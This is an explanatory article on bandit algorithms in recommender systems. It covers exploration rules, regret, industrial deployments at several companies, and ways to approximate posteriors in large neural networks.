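# Bandit algorithms in recommender systems: what they show about learning user preferences under uncertainty

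## Background: how a recommender learns from the responses it chooses to collect

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse and shows them to a particular person. The items may be videos, news stories, songs, products or advertisements. Many of these systems use bandit algorithms, which choose what to show partly to learn how people respond. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler at a machine with several arms can learn what an arm pays only by pulling it, and each time they try a different arm to learn more, they give up a pull of the one that has paid best so far.

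In the lecture *Between the Theory & Practice of Contextual Bandits in Recommender Systems*, Lihong Li (2023) called the version of the bandit problem that recommenders face "the most widely deployed form of RL" (reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions). He listed Amazon, Facebook, Google, Netflix and Spotify among its everyday users. He gave no count to support the claim, which is his judgement as a researcher who has worked on such systems since at least 2010. If he is right, recommenders are the largest source of experience with software that must act on uncertain estimates of people's preferences.

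### From billions of items to one screen

A large model cannot score every item in a huge catalogue before a page loads, so most recommenders work in stages. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes these stages on a Google short-video platform with billions of users. Several retrieval systems first nominate candidates from a corpus of billions of videos. A ranking model then scores and orders the candidates, which now number in the hundreds. Finally, a packing step arranges the list for variety and for the company's business goals. *PI2I* (2026), a paper on retrieval, explains that this stage has to be fast and use little computation, and that the more detailed scoring that follows can only work on the items retrieval lets through.

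According to *TGR* (2026), this cascade has been the industry's common blueprint for a decade, but companies have begun to merge its stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), from a ByteDance team, describes a single transformer (the neural-network design that also underlies large language models) that handles retrieval, a first rough ranking and the final ranking. In production it raised the value of goods sold by 9.74%. A merged system still shows only a handful of items, and it records responses only to those.

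Su and colleagues call the result a closed feedback loop, in which the system trains on responses to its own choices, becomes more confident about the tastes it has already seen, and shows more of the same. The errors that remain are mostly underestimates, because an overrated video gets shown and poor responses bring its estimate down, while an underrated one isn't shown and so produces no data to correct the mistake.

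### The bandit problem and three ways to play it

The contextual bandit problem expresses this limit mathematically. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) defines it as a series of rounds. In each round, the algorithm observes a context, which consists of features describing the user and the available options. It picks one option, called an arm, and receives a reward, which is a number computed from what the user does. It learns nothing about the rewards the other arms would have produced. In the paper, an arm was a news article, and the reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In other applications, an arm may be a thumbnail, a topic or a coupon, and the reward may be minutes watched or money spent.

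The yardstick is regret, the reward lost by not having picked the best option from the start. If $a_t^*$ is the arm with the highest expected reward in round $t$ and $a_t$ is the arm the algorithm picked, regret over $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t^*}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}\right].$$

An algorithm that keeps showing an article with a 5% click rate when another has a 6% rate adds one click of regret per hundred views.

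The obvious policy, called greedy, is to estimate each arm's reward from past data and pick the arm with the highest estimate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can fail. In its example, there are three arms with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the algorithm starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each. If it happens to try the worst arm first and succeeds twice, that arm's estimate rises while the other two stay at 0.5. The algorithm then keeps picking the worst arm, whose estimate settles near 0.7, and never tries the better ones. It can avoid this by exploring, which means showing an option partly to learn about it. Three rules for exploring are common in the field.

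Epsilon-greedy is the simplest strategy. In each round, it picks the arm with the highest estimate with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks an arm uniformly at random, where $\epsilon$ is small, say 5%. Every arm keeps getting trials, so every estimate converges on the true value. But the random picks don't take past results into account, so an arm with a thousand poor results is as likely to be picked at random as an arm nobody has tried.

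Under the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, the algorithm picks the arm with the largest $\hat\mu_a + c_a$, where $\hat\mu_a is the arm's estimated value and $c_a$ is a margin wide enough that the true value very probably lies within $c_a$ of the estimate. In one version that Li and colleagues tested, the margin is $\alpha/\sqrt{n_a}$, where $n_a$ counts how often the algorithm has picked the arm and $\alpha$ is a constant that the engineer tunes. A rarely tried arm therefore has a large margin, which shrinks as the algorithm picks it more often.

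Their own algorithm, LinUCB, brings in the context. It assumes that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the features $x$, fits the weights $\hat\theta_a$ by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), and gives each arm the score

$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x},$$

where the matrix $A_a$ accumulates the features from every round in which the algorithm picked arm $a$. The square root is large for a user unlike those who have already seen the article. An article that thousands of sports fans have seen can therefore still earn a large bonus when the next visitor never reads about sport.

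Thompson sampling uses chance where UCB uses a bonus. For each arm it keeps a posterior, the probability distribution over the arm's unknown reward rate after the data have come in. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw one plausible rate from each arm's posterior.
2. Pick the arm with the highest draw.
3. Observe the user's response.
4. Update that arm's posterior and leave the others alone.

The draw is a plausible long-run rate, such as 6%. Russo and colleagues warn that it is commonly misread as a simulated click. The rule picks each arm with exactly the probability that the arm is the best, given the data so far.

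### Two items with the same click rate

Suppose a site has two items. Item A got 50 clicks in 1,000 views and item B got 1 click in 20. Both have a click rate of 5%, so comparing raw averages gives no reason to prefer either.

Thompson sampling usually starts from the uniform prior, which treats every click rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any views. This prior is the distribution Beta(1, 1), and updating a Beta distribution only requires counting. Each click adds one to the first parameter, and each view without a click adds one to the second. The mean of Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$.

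| | Views | Clicks | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1,000 | 50 | Beta(51, 951) | 5.1% | 0.7 points |
| Item B | 20 | 1 | Beta(2, 20) | 9.1% | 6.0 points |

In one round the draws might be 5.4% for A and 8.2% for B, so the system shows B. If the user clicks, B's posterior becomes Beta(3, 20), with a mean of 13.0%. If not, it becomes Beta(2, 21), with a mean of 8.7%. In another round the draws might be 4.9% for A and 2.7% for B, so the system shows A. A's draws vary little from round to round, while B's range from under 1% to over 20%.

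B's posterior draw is higher than A's about 70% of the time. A's draw is nearly always close to 5.1%, so this is roughly the chance that B's draw exceeds 5.1%. Under B's posterior, Beta(2, 20), the chance of a draw above $x$ is $(1-x)^{20}(1+20x)$, which is about 0.71 at $x = 0.051$.

A good part of that 71% comes from the prior. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), amounts to one imaginary click and one imaginary miss, which barely shifts A but raises B's mean from 5% to 9.1%. With a Beta(1, 19) prior, which has a mean of 5% and the weight of twenty views, B wins about 41% of draws. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the gaming platform Roblox, reports that deployed systems often use the uniform prior even though it gives an unseen item an expected success rate of 50%.

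Exploration declines automatically as data accumulate. If B reaches 1,000 views with 30 clicks, its draw exceeds A's about once in a hundred rounds. For the original pair, by contrast, UCB with $\alpha = 1$ scores A at 5% plus 3.2 points and B at 5% plus 22.4 points, so it shows B in every round until new data close the gap between the scores.

B's wide posterior is an example of epistemic uncertainty, which more data of the same kind would reduce. The remaining uncertainty is noise. After a million views, the system's estimate of A's click rate might be accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the system still could not predict whether the next viewer will click. Collecting extra data is worthwhile only when it reduces epistemic uncertainty. An item with a known click rate of 50% has the least predictable outcome, but showing it again provides almost no new information.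 The boundary between epistemic uncertainty and noise depends on what the system records. If it starts logging the time of day, for example, some of the apparent noise may turn out to be predictable.

### From clinical trials to the Yahoo front page

Thompson (1933) proposed what is now called Thompson sampling in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, as a way to choose between two treatments. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restated the rule as assigning a share $P$ of the cases to the first treatment, where $P$ is the probability that it is the better one. The risk of wrongly assigning someone to the first treatment then equals the risk of wrongly assigning someone to the second. His formula for $P$ under uniform priors gives the same 0.71 for items A and B above.

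The sums were laborious by hand, so Thompson built a machine out of the lid of a cardboard box. He shuffled bright and dulled ball bearings in it, and the order in which they lined up decided the next treatment. In four runs of 40 trials each, he compared a treatment that always failed with one that failed about half the time. The worse treatment received 5, 9, 7 and 5 of the trials, compared with 20 per run under an even split.

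Researchers mostly ignored the method for decades, and the best-known early test of a contextual bandit in recommendation used UCB instead. In 2010 Li and colleagues tested LinUCB offline on data from a panel of Yahoo's front page that featured one article from a pool chosen by editors. They replayed about 36 million events from May 2009, in which the site had picked the article at random, and kept only those where the algorithm's pick matched the logged one. LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy rule that ignored who the user was.

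Most of that gain came from the user features, since epsilon-greedy with the same features also beat the baseline by 10.8%. The exploration rule mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data to learn from, a LinUCB variant that shares some weights across articles beat the baseline by 20.1%, compared with 8.8% for epsilon-greedy with the same features.

A year later, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, Chapelle and Li argued for the older method. Their advertising test used real pages, users and ads, but they generated the clicks from a known formula so they could compute regret directly. Thompson sampling had a click-rate regret of 3.72%, against 4.14% for LinUCB, 4.98% for epsilon-greedy, 5.00% for a greedy rule with no exploration and 31.95% for random choice. These figures are for each method's best setting. For Thompson sampling, that meant narrowing the posterior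 to half its width; the unmodified version had a regret of 3.81%. The greedy rule did surprisingly well. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing mix of users and pages may have forced some exploration anyway.

Their simulations also showed that UCB's regret relative to Thompson sampling grew when feedback was delayed, from 2.65 times as high with immediate feedback to 3.82 times with feedback only every thousand rounds. UCB is deterministic, so it can repeat a bad choice between updates, while Thompson sampling's random draws spread the risk across different options. All of these older results come from small linear and logistic models. Today's recommenders are large neural networks, for which engineers can only approximate the posterior.

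### What the regret theorems guarantee

The experiments did not establish whether Thompson sampling works in general. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that with $N$ arms and $T$ rounds its expected total regret is at most of order $\sqrt{NT \ln T}$, whatever the arms' true rates. No algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{NT}$ in the worst case, so Thompson sampling is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives the same bound. When the gaps between the arms are fixed, total regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

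Regret of order $\sqrt{NT \ln T}$ grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero, but it can take many rounds to become small. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound for ten arms allows an average loss of about 0.012 clicks per view after a million rounds and 0.0014 after a hundred million. For a site with a 5% click rate, the first figure is nearly a quarter of its clicks.

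The proof assumes that each arm's reward distribution stays fixed and that rewards arrive immediately, but recommenders routinely violate both assumptions. Su and colleagues doubt whether the theoretical advantage over greedy rules holds in industrial systems, where feedback is noisy and delayed. Li told his students that regret analysis gives a first-order answer that can be too loose, coarse and optimistic, though the simplified model is good enough in many applications.

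A better theorem would fix those faults, but regret would still be measured in reward, which someone has to define. In Russo and colleagues' notation, the system observes an outcome $y$ and computes a reward $r(y)$, where $r$ is "a known function that represents the agent's preferences". The algorithm has a posterior over how people will respond, but not over $r$. If the reward is changed from clicks to minutes watched, the theorem still holds, but the best arm may be different.

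### Uncertainty about responses and uncertainty about the reward

Recommendation therefore involves two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about responses concerns how a user will act if shown an item. Uncertainty about the reward concerns how far the recorded actions reflect what the user wants, meaning what they would endorse on reflection. Bandit algorithms address uncertainty about responses. Uncertainty about the reward arises even with a signal as simple as a click. Li warns that treating a click as a thumbs-up is noisy, since people also click on items because of their position on the page.

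When a bandit algorithm uses clicks as its reward, exploration narrows its posterior over click rates but doesn't test the assumption that a click means approval. Suppose an office manager puts out a bowl of sweets and counts what is left each evening. After a year she can forecast how many will go on a Tuesday to within a handful, and by trying different brands she can work out which one empties the bowl fastest. She still doesn't know whether her colleagues are glad the bowl is there. Some of those who eat the most might vote to have it removed, and she couldn't tell that from her count.

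## Finding out what a deployed system is uncertain about

Companies apply the word "bandit" to quite different systems. One keeps a posterior for every item and draws from it on each request. Another picks whatever has the highest estimate and adds a few random choices. Four questions help someone who has to judge a system, or take it over from another team, to find out which kind they have:

1. What is the reward?
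2. Which quantity has a probability distribution over it, or at least a margin of error?
3. Does that distribution affect what users see?
4. On what share of the traffic?

The second answer is easy to get wrong because nearly every recommender outputs probabilities. When a model gives a video a 4% chance of a like, that number is a point estimate, a single guess at the like rate. It is the same 4% whether a million people have seen the video or nobody has. The last two questions help prevent overrating a system, because a team can compute uncertainty and still rank by the point estimate, and a method that did well in a two-week test may never have reached most users.

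### A posterior over twenty seconds of watching

In *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024) describe a test on Facebook Reels, Meta's short-video service. They attached an epinet, a small extra network that supplies approximate posterior draws, to one of the systems that nominate new videos for the ranking model.

The reward in the test was a watch score of 0 or 1. A video of 20 seconds or more scored 1 if the user watched at least 20 seconds, a video of 10 to 20 seconds if the user finished it, and a shorter video only if the user played it through more than once. The posterior was over the probability of scoring 1. It determined which videos this one system nominated, though the ranking model could still drop them. The test ran for five days, with about 12 million users in the test group.

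The engineers could therefore be unsure whether a given person would watch 20 seconds, and the algorithm would explore to test this. They had fixed the 20-second threshold in advance. Someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after 20 seconds counts as a success, and someone who watches an eight-second clip once and enjoys it counts as a failure.

### Spotify's Home page: a bandit with no posterior

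Spotify has gone further with deployment but has done less with uncertainty. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the company deployed on its Home page in March 2025. The page consists of shelves, each holding music, podcasts or audiobooks. Listening history on Spotify is mostly music, which makes it hard to give podcasts enough weight. How much people want podcasts also changes with the hour, the day of the week and the device.

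The system builds on an older technique called calibration, which picks shelves that are relevant and also add up to a target mix of content types. It chooses the set of shelves $I$ that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,s(I) \;-\; \lambda \sum_c p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c\mid I)}.$$

Here $s(I)$ is the total relevance score, $p(c)$ is the target share of content type $c$, $q(c\mid I)$ is that type's actual share of the page, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mix matters. The sum is zero when the page matches the target. If the target is 70% music and 30% podcasts, the sum is 0.006 for a page with a 75/25 split and 0.154 for a page with a 90/10 split.

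Earlier versions took the target from the user's past listening. In the new system, a contextual bandit chooses the target, with a fixed list of possible mixes as its arms. A neural network with two hidden layers predicts, for each mix, the chance that the user will stream something from the resulting page. Its inputs include past listening, country, device and time of day. The reward is 1 if the user engages with any shelf and 0 otherwise, so streaming one song counts as much as listening all evening.

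The system uses an epsilon-greedy rule, choosing a random mix 1.5% of the time. Feijer and colleagues tried drawing that mix uniformly from the list and from a bell curve centred on the user's past mix. The bell curve worked better, because uniform draws often produced pages far from the user's interests and yielded few successes to learn from. But with the bell curve, the system will rarely try a podcast-heavy page on someone who has only ever played music, so it collects little evidence about how that person would respond. The exploration rate is also the same for a listener with ten years of history and one who joined yesterday.

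Feijer and colleagues evaluated the new policy offline with inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the old system's probability of making the choice it made. If the new policy would pick a mix half the time and the old one picked it 5% of the time, each logged outcome for that mix counts ten times. They capped these weights so that a few rare events couldn't dominate the result. They measured whether the top shelf matched the type of content the user went on to stream. Podcast accuracy rose by 25.6% and overall accuracy by 7.2% compared with a target based on the last 90 days of listening. The gains were 35% and 10.2% over a target based on the last seven days, and 16.6% and 2.8% over a fixed mix for everyone.

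The live A/B test used the 90-day version as its control:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Streams per podcast shelf shown | +36.6% |
| Streams per shelf shown, all types | +3.93% |
| Share of users starting a stream from Home | +1.54% |
| Total minutes streamed on Spotify | +1.28% |

These are useful gains for a product with more than 600 million users, but a stronger control was available. The offline figures imply that the fixed mix had beaten the 90-day version by about 4% on overall accuracy. Feijer and colleagues also give no margins of error. The test compared a network that uses context with a rule that uses averages, so we can't tell from it how much the 1.5% of random picks contributed. A purely greedy network might have done about as well, at least for a while.

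Feijer and colleagues write that their formulation "focuses on short-term engagement", and they plan to look for reward signals that combine long-term satisfaction with business value. They also leave UCB exploration to future work, though they note that it has beaten epsilon-greedy in many settings.

### Target's product pages: a margin that changes the order

At the American retailer Target, a margin of error did change what shoppers saw. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on the product pages that people reach from search engines and social media. Most of these visitors have not logged in, so the company knows little about them beyond the product they are viewing. Each page has room for seven carousels of recommended products. The algorithm chose which of 18 candidates, such as "Users also Viewed", to show and in what order.

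The algorithm was LinUCB, which Li and colleagues had tried on Yahoo's news articles sixteen years earlier. The reward was 1 if the shopper clicked on a carousel and 0 if not. LinUCB adds a margin for unfamiliar combinations of product and visitor. The matrix used to compute this margin also gives the posterior variance in a Bayesian linear regression, up to a factor for noise. Target updated the model once a day. LinUCB is deterministic, so between updates, two visitors with identical features and the same eligible carousels would see the carousels in the same order.

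The test ran for almost two weeks on 30% of traffic. Half of that traffic got the bandit, and the other half got a fixed order that was the same for every product category.

| Measure | Change on web | Change in app |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | +4.9% | +2.4% |
| Order conversion | +2.8% | +0.23% |
| Items added to cart per visitor | +1.5% | +1.1% |
| Share of visitors who bought | +2.2% | +0.2% |

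Rath and colleagues report that all these differences are statistically significant. The gains in orders are encouraging because the algorithm was optimising clicks and could have raised clicks without raising orders. But the control ignored both the visitor and the product, so the test can't separate the benefit of the confidence margin from the benefit of knowing which product the visitor is looking at.

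Rath and colleagues also plot a daily regret curve that flattens after three days. They could not observe true regret because the log has no clicks for carousels that the page did not show, so they estimated the missing clicks with a logistic regression. The flat curve therefore mostly means that LinUCB's choices had come to match the regression's predictions.

Bandit algorithms can be compared offline when the logging system made some of its choices at random, with known probabilities. Li and colleagues compared several this way in 2010, and Spotify did so for its Home page. The claim that missing clicks make offline comparison "inherently infeasible" is therefore too strong. LinUCB makes no random choices, so a company that uses it has a practical reason to add some randomness if it wants to test its next algorithm on old data.

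### What X's published code contains

The social network X is an unusual case because we can try to answer the four questions from its source code. Pensler reported in August, in *Auf GitHub* (2026), that the company had published the code that assembles its For You feed. Two writers have since examined the code with AI tools and described it. Their accounts are second-hand, and the published code may not match what X runs.

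According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the ranking model predicts about sixty quantities for each post and viewer. Most are probabilities of actions, such as liking, replying, muting or reporting. The code multiplies each prediction by a weight from a configuration file and adds up the results. In the version the blog post describes, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, so a 10% chance of a like added as much to the score as a 1% chance of a reply. The blog post mentions no distribution over any of these predictions in the main ranking.

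X's code contains something like a posterior, but only in a side branch that affects one place in the feed. This separate step helps posts that few people have seen by lifting one of them to around the 15th or 16th place. A feed has 35 posts, so this exploration takes up at most 3% of it. In an optional mode, which is off by default, the code chooses the post by drawing from a probability distribution over each candidate's like rate. This is in effect Thompson sampling.

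X may have switched the sampler on since. Mick writes in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread on the early December 2026 release, that early likes determine which fresh post gets the place. The sampler would produce that behaviour, but so would a simple count of likes.

Mick also tracks the weights, which have changed a good deal. The weight on a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, in four steps. He gives the like weight as 0.708, up from 0.5 in the earlier blog post. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading. People at X evidently have doubts about what the feed should reward, and they respond by editing the configuration file. At any given time, the formula uses a single value for each weight, with no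 range around it.

### Eight answers, and one assumption behind them

The table compares these systems, counting variants separately, with the Yahoo test of 2010.

| System | Reward | Quantity with a distribution or margin | Does it affect what users see? | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo front page, LinUCB test | Click | Each article's click rate for this user | Only in replayed logs | None live |
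| Facebook Reels, ordinary system for new videos | Watch score, likes, shares and viewing time | None | No | Control group, about 12 million users |
| Facebook Reels with epinet | Watch score | Chance of a watch score of 1 | Yes, at the nomination stage | Test group, about 12 million users for five days |
| Spotify Home | Engagement with any shelf | None | No | 1.5% random picks |
| Target product pages | Click on a carousel | Each carousel's expected reward | Yes | 15%, for almost two weeks |
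| X, main ranking | Weighted sum of about sixty predictions | None described | No | Whole feed |
| X, place for little-seen posts | Same weighted sum | None by default | No | At most one post in 35 |
| X, optional sampler | Like rate | Each candidate's like rate | Yes, if switched on | Off by default |

Every distribution in the table covers a response (a click, a like or a stretch of watching) rather than what users want, because the designers assume the objective is already known. Jeon and colleagues state openly their assumption that the designer has a concrete objective and can write it down as a known reward function, which in practice is "a suitable weighting of the various labels (like, share, etc.)". Spotify's podcast bandit, whose reward takes weeks to arrive, also uses a fixed and known formula.

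In symbols, suppose a user can respond to item $a$ in $K$ ways, and $p_k(x,a)$ is the chance of response $k$ in context $x$. The expected reward is then

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(x,a).$$

A bandit algorithm can have a posterior over the probabilities $p_k$ and narrow it by exploring, but the weights $w_k$ are constants that someone set. Suppose one video gets likes from 4% of viewers and shares from 1%, and a second gets likes from 2% and shares from 2%. If a like and a share each count for 1, the first video scores higher, 0.05 to 0.04. If a share counts for 5 instead, the second scores higher, 0.12 to 0.09. The two videos tie when a share is worth two likes, and an engineer who knew all four rates exactly would still have to decide whether a share is worth more than that.

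Li shows how broad that decision is in his 2023 lecture, where he lists clicks, subscriptions, listening time, sales, inferred satisfaction with search results and even healthcare measurements as possible rewards. The bandit framework accepts any of them. A partial exception he covers is the dueling bandit, which compares two ranking functions and learns from which one's results users prefer. It doesn't need an absolute score for each item, and Li considers relative feedback more reliable. The algorithm treats the utility behind users' choices as unknown and searches for the ranking function that maximises it, which comes closer to uncertainty about preferences. But when the comparisons come from clicks on a merged list, someone has still assumed that people click on what they prefer.

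### How widely companies use bandits, and how widely posteriors

Li claimed that contextual bandits are the most widely deployed form of reinforcement learning. People often make the broader claim that bandits are the most widely deployed form of learning under uncertainty about preferences. Li was describing a type of problem. This problem arises in any recommender that learns from responses to its own recommendations, however it chooses them, and Li remarks that engineers sometimes solve it "without knowing it".

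The claim is plausible when read that way. There are more examples than the five firms Li named and the systems at Target and X. Rath and colleagues cite Online Matching, a large-scale bandit system at YouTube, and Roblox has reported on Thompson sampling for new items. Companies also sell bandits as a service, such as the tools Li pointed to on the Amazon and Microsoft clouds.

Microsoft has discontinued one of those products, Azure Personalizer, which learned from rewards that customers sent to it. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer terminology*, customers could not create new instances after 20 September 2023, which was eight weeks before Li gave his lecture. Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* gives 1 October 2026 as the retirement date. This is weak evidence about demand for bandits in general, because Microsoft recommends that customers move to an open-source version called learning-loop,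 and the large platforms build their own systems. It does remove one of the easier ways for smaller companies to use bandits, and one of the examples behind Li's claim.

Jeon and colleagues write that "many production recommendation systems keep only a point estimate", rather than a posterior, and they call this the standard method in the field. They give no count, and they had a reason to stress the point because their paper offers a remedy. But they work in the industry they were describing, and Meta's own control group fits the description. Su and colleagues, writing about a Google platform, report that companies have found efficient exploration hard to deploy. They see the main obstacle as measuring its benefit well enough to justify switching from a system that only exploits what it has already learned.

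Epsilon-greedy avoids much of that difficulty, which may explain why a company like Spotify would choose it. An engineer can add it to an existing model in an afternoon, and even if every random page failed completely, Spotify would directly lose only 1.5% of the reward it could otherwise expect. Jeon and colleagues object that the rule's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and they infer that it never identifies the best arm. Regret does grow that way when the rate of random picks is fixed, but the inference is wrong in the basic bandit problem. There, the random picks eventually reveal the best arm, and regret keeps growing because the system continues to make them.

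So the popular claim holds up for bandit problems, and probably for simple exploration rules. It has much less support for systems that represent their uncertainty, and nobody appears to have published a count of either. At Facebook and Target, uncertainty estimates changed what people saw only in tests lasting two weeks or less. The system that Spotify's engineers report having fully deployed has no such estimate.

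## Approximating a posterior inside a large neural network

Thompson sampling needs a posterior to draw from, whereas epsilon-greedy needs only the model's top pick. Two counters are enough to represent the posterior for a single click rate. But a large recommender predicts responses using a neural network with millions or billions of weights, and no short list of counts summarises what the data imply about those weights.

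Bayes' rule is still easy to write down. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $y_i$ is the response to the $i$-th recommendation $x_i$, the posterior is

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

The posterior is hard to compute because it requires an integral over every possible setting of the weights. With a Beta prior and click data, the integral has a closed formula, so the posterior can be updated by counting. For a neural network it has no closed formula, and brute force is infeasible because trying just two values for each of a million weights would take $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ evaluations.

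A common fallback treats the posterior as a bell curve around the best-fitting weights. This needs a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, because an error in one weight can offset an error in another. In *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems*, Zhu and Van Roy (2023) estimated the memory needed to store this matrix and the number of operations needed to invert it for their two test networks. The network with about a million weights would need 7.45 terabytes and on the order of $10^{18}$ operations, and the one with ten million would need 745 terabytes and on the order of $10^{21}$. Both networks are small by current standards. At the same precision, the matrix for a model with nine billion weights would take up about 650 exabytes.

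Engineers can keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which assumes that errors in different weights are independent. *Distilled Thompson Sampling* (Namkoong, Daulton and Bakshy, 2020) states that this cuts the work for one draw from order $n^2$ to order $n$, where $n$ is the number of weights. It also cites an earlier comparison in which Thompson sampling often performed worse with such shortcuts. This could happen when the data determine the sum of two weights much more precisely than their difference. Under independence, the sum and the difference have the same variance, so the approximation must be wrong about at least one of them.

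### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble avoids the matrix by training several copies of the network, each from different random starting weights and sometimes on a different resample of the data. The copies' predictions tend to be similar for items with plenty of data and to differ for the rest. To imitate Thompson sampling, the system picks one copy at random for each request and uses its ranking.

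Jeon and colleagues, who ran their epinet on Facebook Reels, consider ensembles reliable but write that an ensemble typically needs about 100 copies of the network. The computation required rises in proportion to the number of copies, so they ruled out testing an ensemble at Facebook's scale.

The copies don't have to be complete, though. In one experiment, Su and colleagues copied only the final layers of a ranking model, making five "heads" that shared the lower layers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a study of how to choose questions for human feedback, attaches an ensemble of 100 small heads to a reward model with about nine billion weights. The heads add very little to that total, so an ensemble of this size is practical. But there is still only one estimate of the shared layers. If those layers give two videos the same features, each head will predict the same response to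 both, however differently viewers would react.

Dropout takes even less computation. It began as a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. An engineer can leave dropout on after training, run the same input through several times, and treat the spread of the predictions as a measure of uncertainty. *Are Recommenders Self-Aware?* (2025) uses this spread, among other measures, to estimate how good a list of recommendations is. To save computation, it applies dropout only to the numbers that represent the user. Zhu and Van Roy wrote in 2023 that practitioners adopted dropout and ensembles more often than other methods of this type.

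Jeon and colleagues reject dropout for exploration because its variance does not go to zero even with unlimited data. A model that simply adds up weighted features shows why. If each feature $x_j$ has weight $w_j$ and dropout switches it off half the time, the variance of the prediction is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2.$$

This formula does not include the number of views. As data accumulate, the weights settle and the variance levels off at some positive value. A Thompson sampler built on dropout would therefore keep exploring a video after a million views. It could also neglect a new video whose weighted features happened to be small.

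### Neural-linear: a posterior over the last layer

The last step of many recommendation networks is a linear regression, or a logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The earlier layers turn raw data about the user and the video into a list of features, $\phi$. The neural-linear method treats these features as given and computes a posterior only for the weights of the last step. Su and colleagues built it into the ranking stage of the Google short-video platform described earlier, where the reward was 1 if the user watched more than a set share of the video.

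Under the method's assumptions, the posterior for the score of a video with features $\phi$ is a normal distribution:

$$\mathcal{N}\!\left(\phi^\top\hat\beta,\;\; \sigma^2\,\phi^\top \Sigma^{-1}\phi\right), \qquad \Sigma = \varepsilon I + \sum_{\tau}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top.$$

Here $\hat\beta$ holds the estimated weights, $\sigma^2$ is a noise constant, $\varepsilon$ is a very small number that keeps the matrix invertible, and the sum runs over past views. The variance has the same form as the squared margin in LinUCB, but a network supplies the features and all videos share one matrix. In *Uncertainty of Joint Neural Contextual Bandit*, a paper from Meta, Guo and Zhu (2024) explain that a separate matrix for every item could mean maintaining millions or even billions of matrices.

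Suppose $\phi$ has length 1 and the log contains 40 earlier views with exactly these features, while all other views have unrelated ones. The variance is then about $\sigma^2/40$. With 4,000 such views it is about $\sigma^2/4000$, even if each was of a different video. Data on similar videos therefore reduces the uncertainty about a new one.

The main engineering problem was that the matrix changes with every view and inverting it is slow. Su and colleagues therefore had the system add each example's features to a running matrix during training, but compute the inverse only once, at the end of the run. The system serves users with that fixed copy until the next run. The features are 128 from the network plus several facts about the user and the video, so the matrix is much smaller than one for the whole network. They used a pseudo-inverse, a substitute that works even when a matrix has no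 true inverse, because it was faster in training than the more accurate alternative they tried. The pseudo-inverse gives zero variance to any combination of features that it treats as absent from the data, which is a drawback for exploration. The constant $\varepsilon$, set to one millionth, is meant to keep the inversion stable.

Fitting a new logistic regression after every view would take a lot of computation, and the production model already predicted whether a user would finish a video, so they also used that prediction as the posterior mean. They put it on the logit scale, where a logistic regression adds up its terms before converting the total into a probability. The system draws a score for each video from a normal distribution centred on that mean, converts the scores into probabilities, and ranks the videos by them.

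To set the noise constant, Su and colleagues trained five separate models, measured how much their predictions differed, and chose $\sigma^2 = 10$ so that their method's uncertainty estimates had roughly the same order of magnitude as those differences. They describe the ensemble as a ground truth that takes a lot of computation to obtain. Five models is far fewer than the hundred that Jeon and colleagues consider necessary, although averaging over many videos would make the comparison steadier.

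#### What the six-week test found

Su and colleagues ran the method for six weeks, with 0.3% of traffic in the test group and 0.3% in a control group that got the ordinary ranking. They counted positive interactions with recently published videos:

| Age of video | Change in positive interactions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | +1.49% | 1.20 to 1.77% |
| Up to 3 hours | +1.51% | 1.24 to 1.77% |
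| Up to 12 hours | +1.45% | 1.19 to 1.71% |
| Up to 1 day | +1.43% | 1.18 to 1.69% |
| Up to 3 days | +2.55% | 2.30 to 2.81% |
| Up to 12 days | +1.16% | 0.92 to 1.41% |

The average user also responded positively to 1.25% more topics. A model based on survey answers predicted that more users were satisfied each day. Su and colleagues suggest that exploration helped people find new interests and that people on this service prefer fresh videos.

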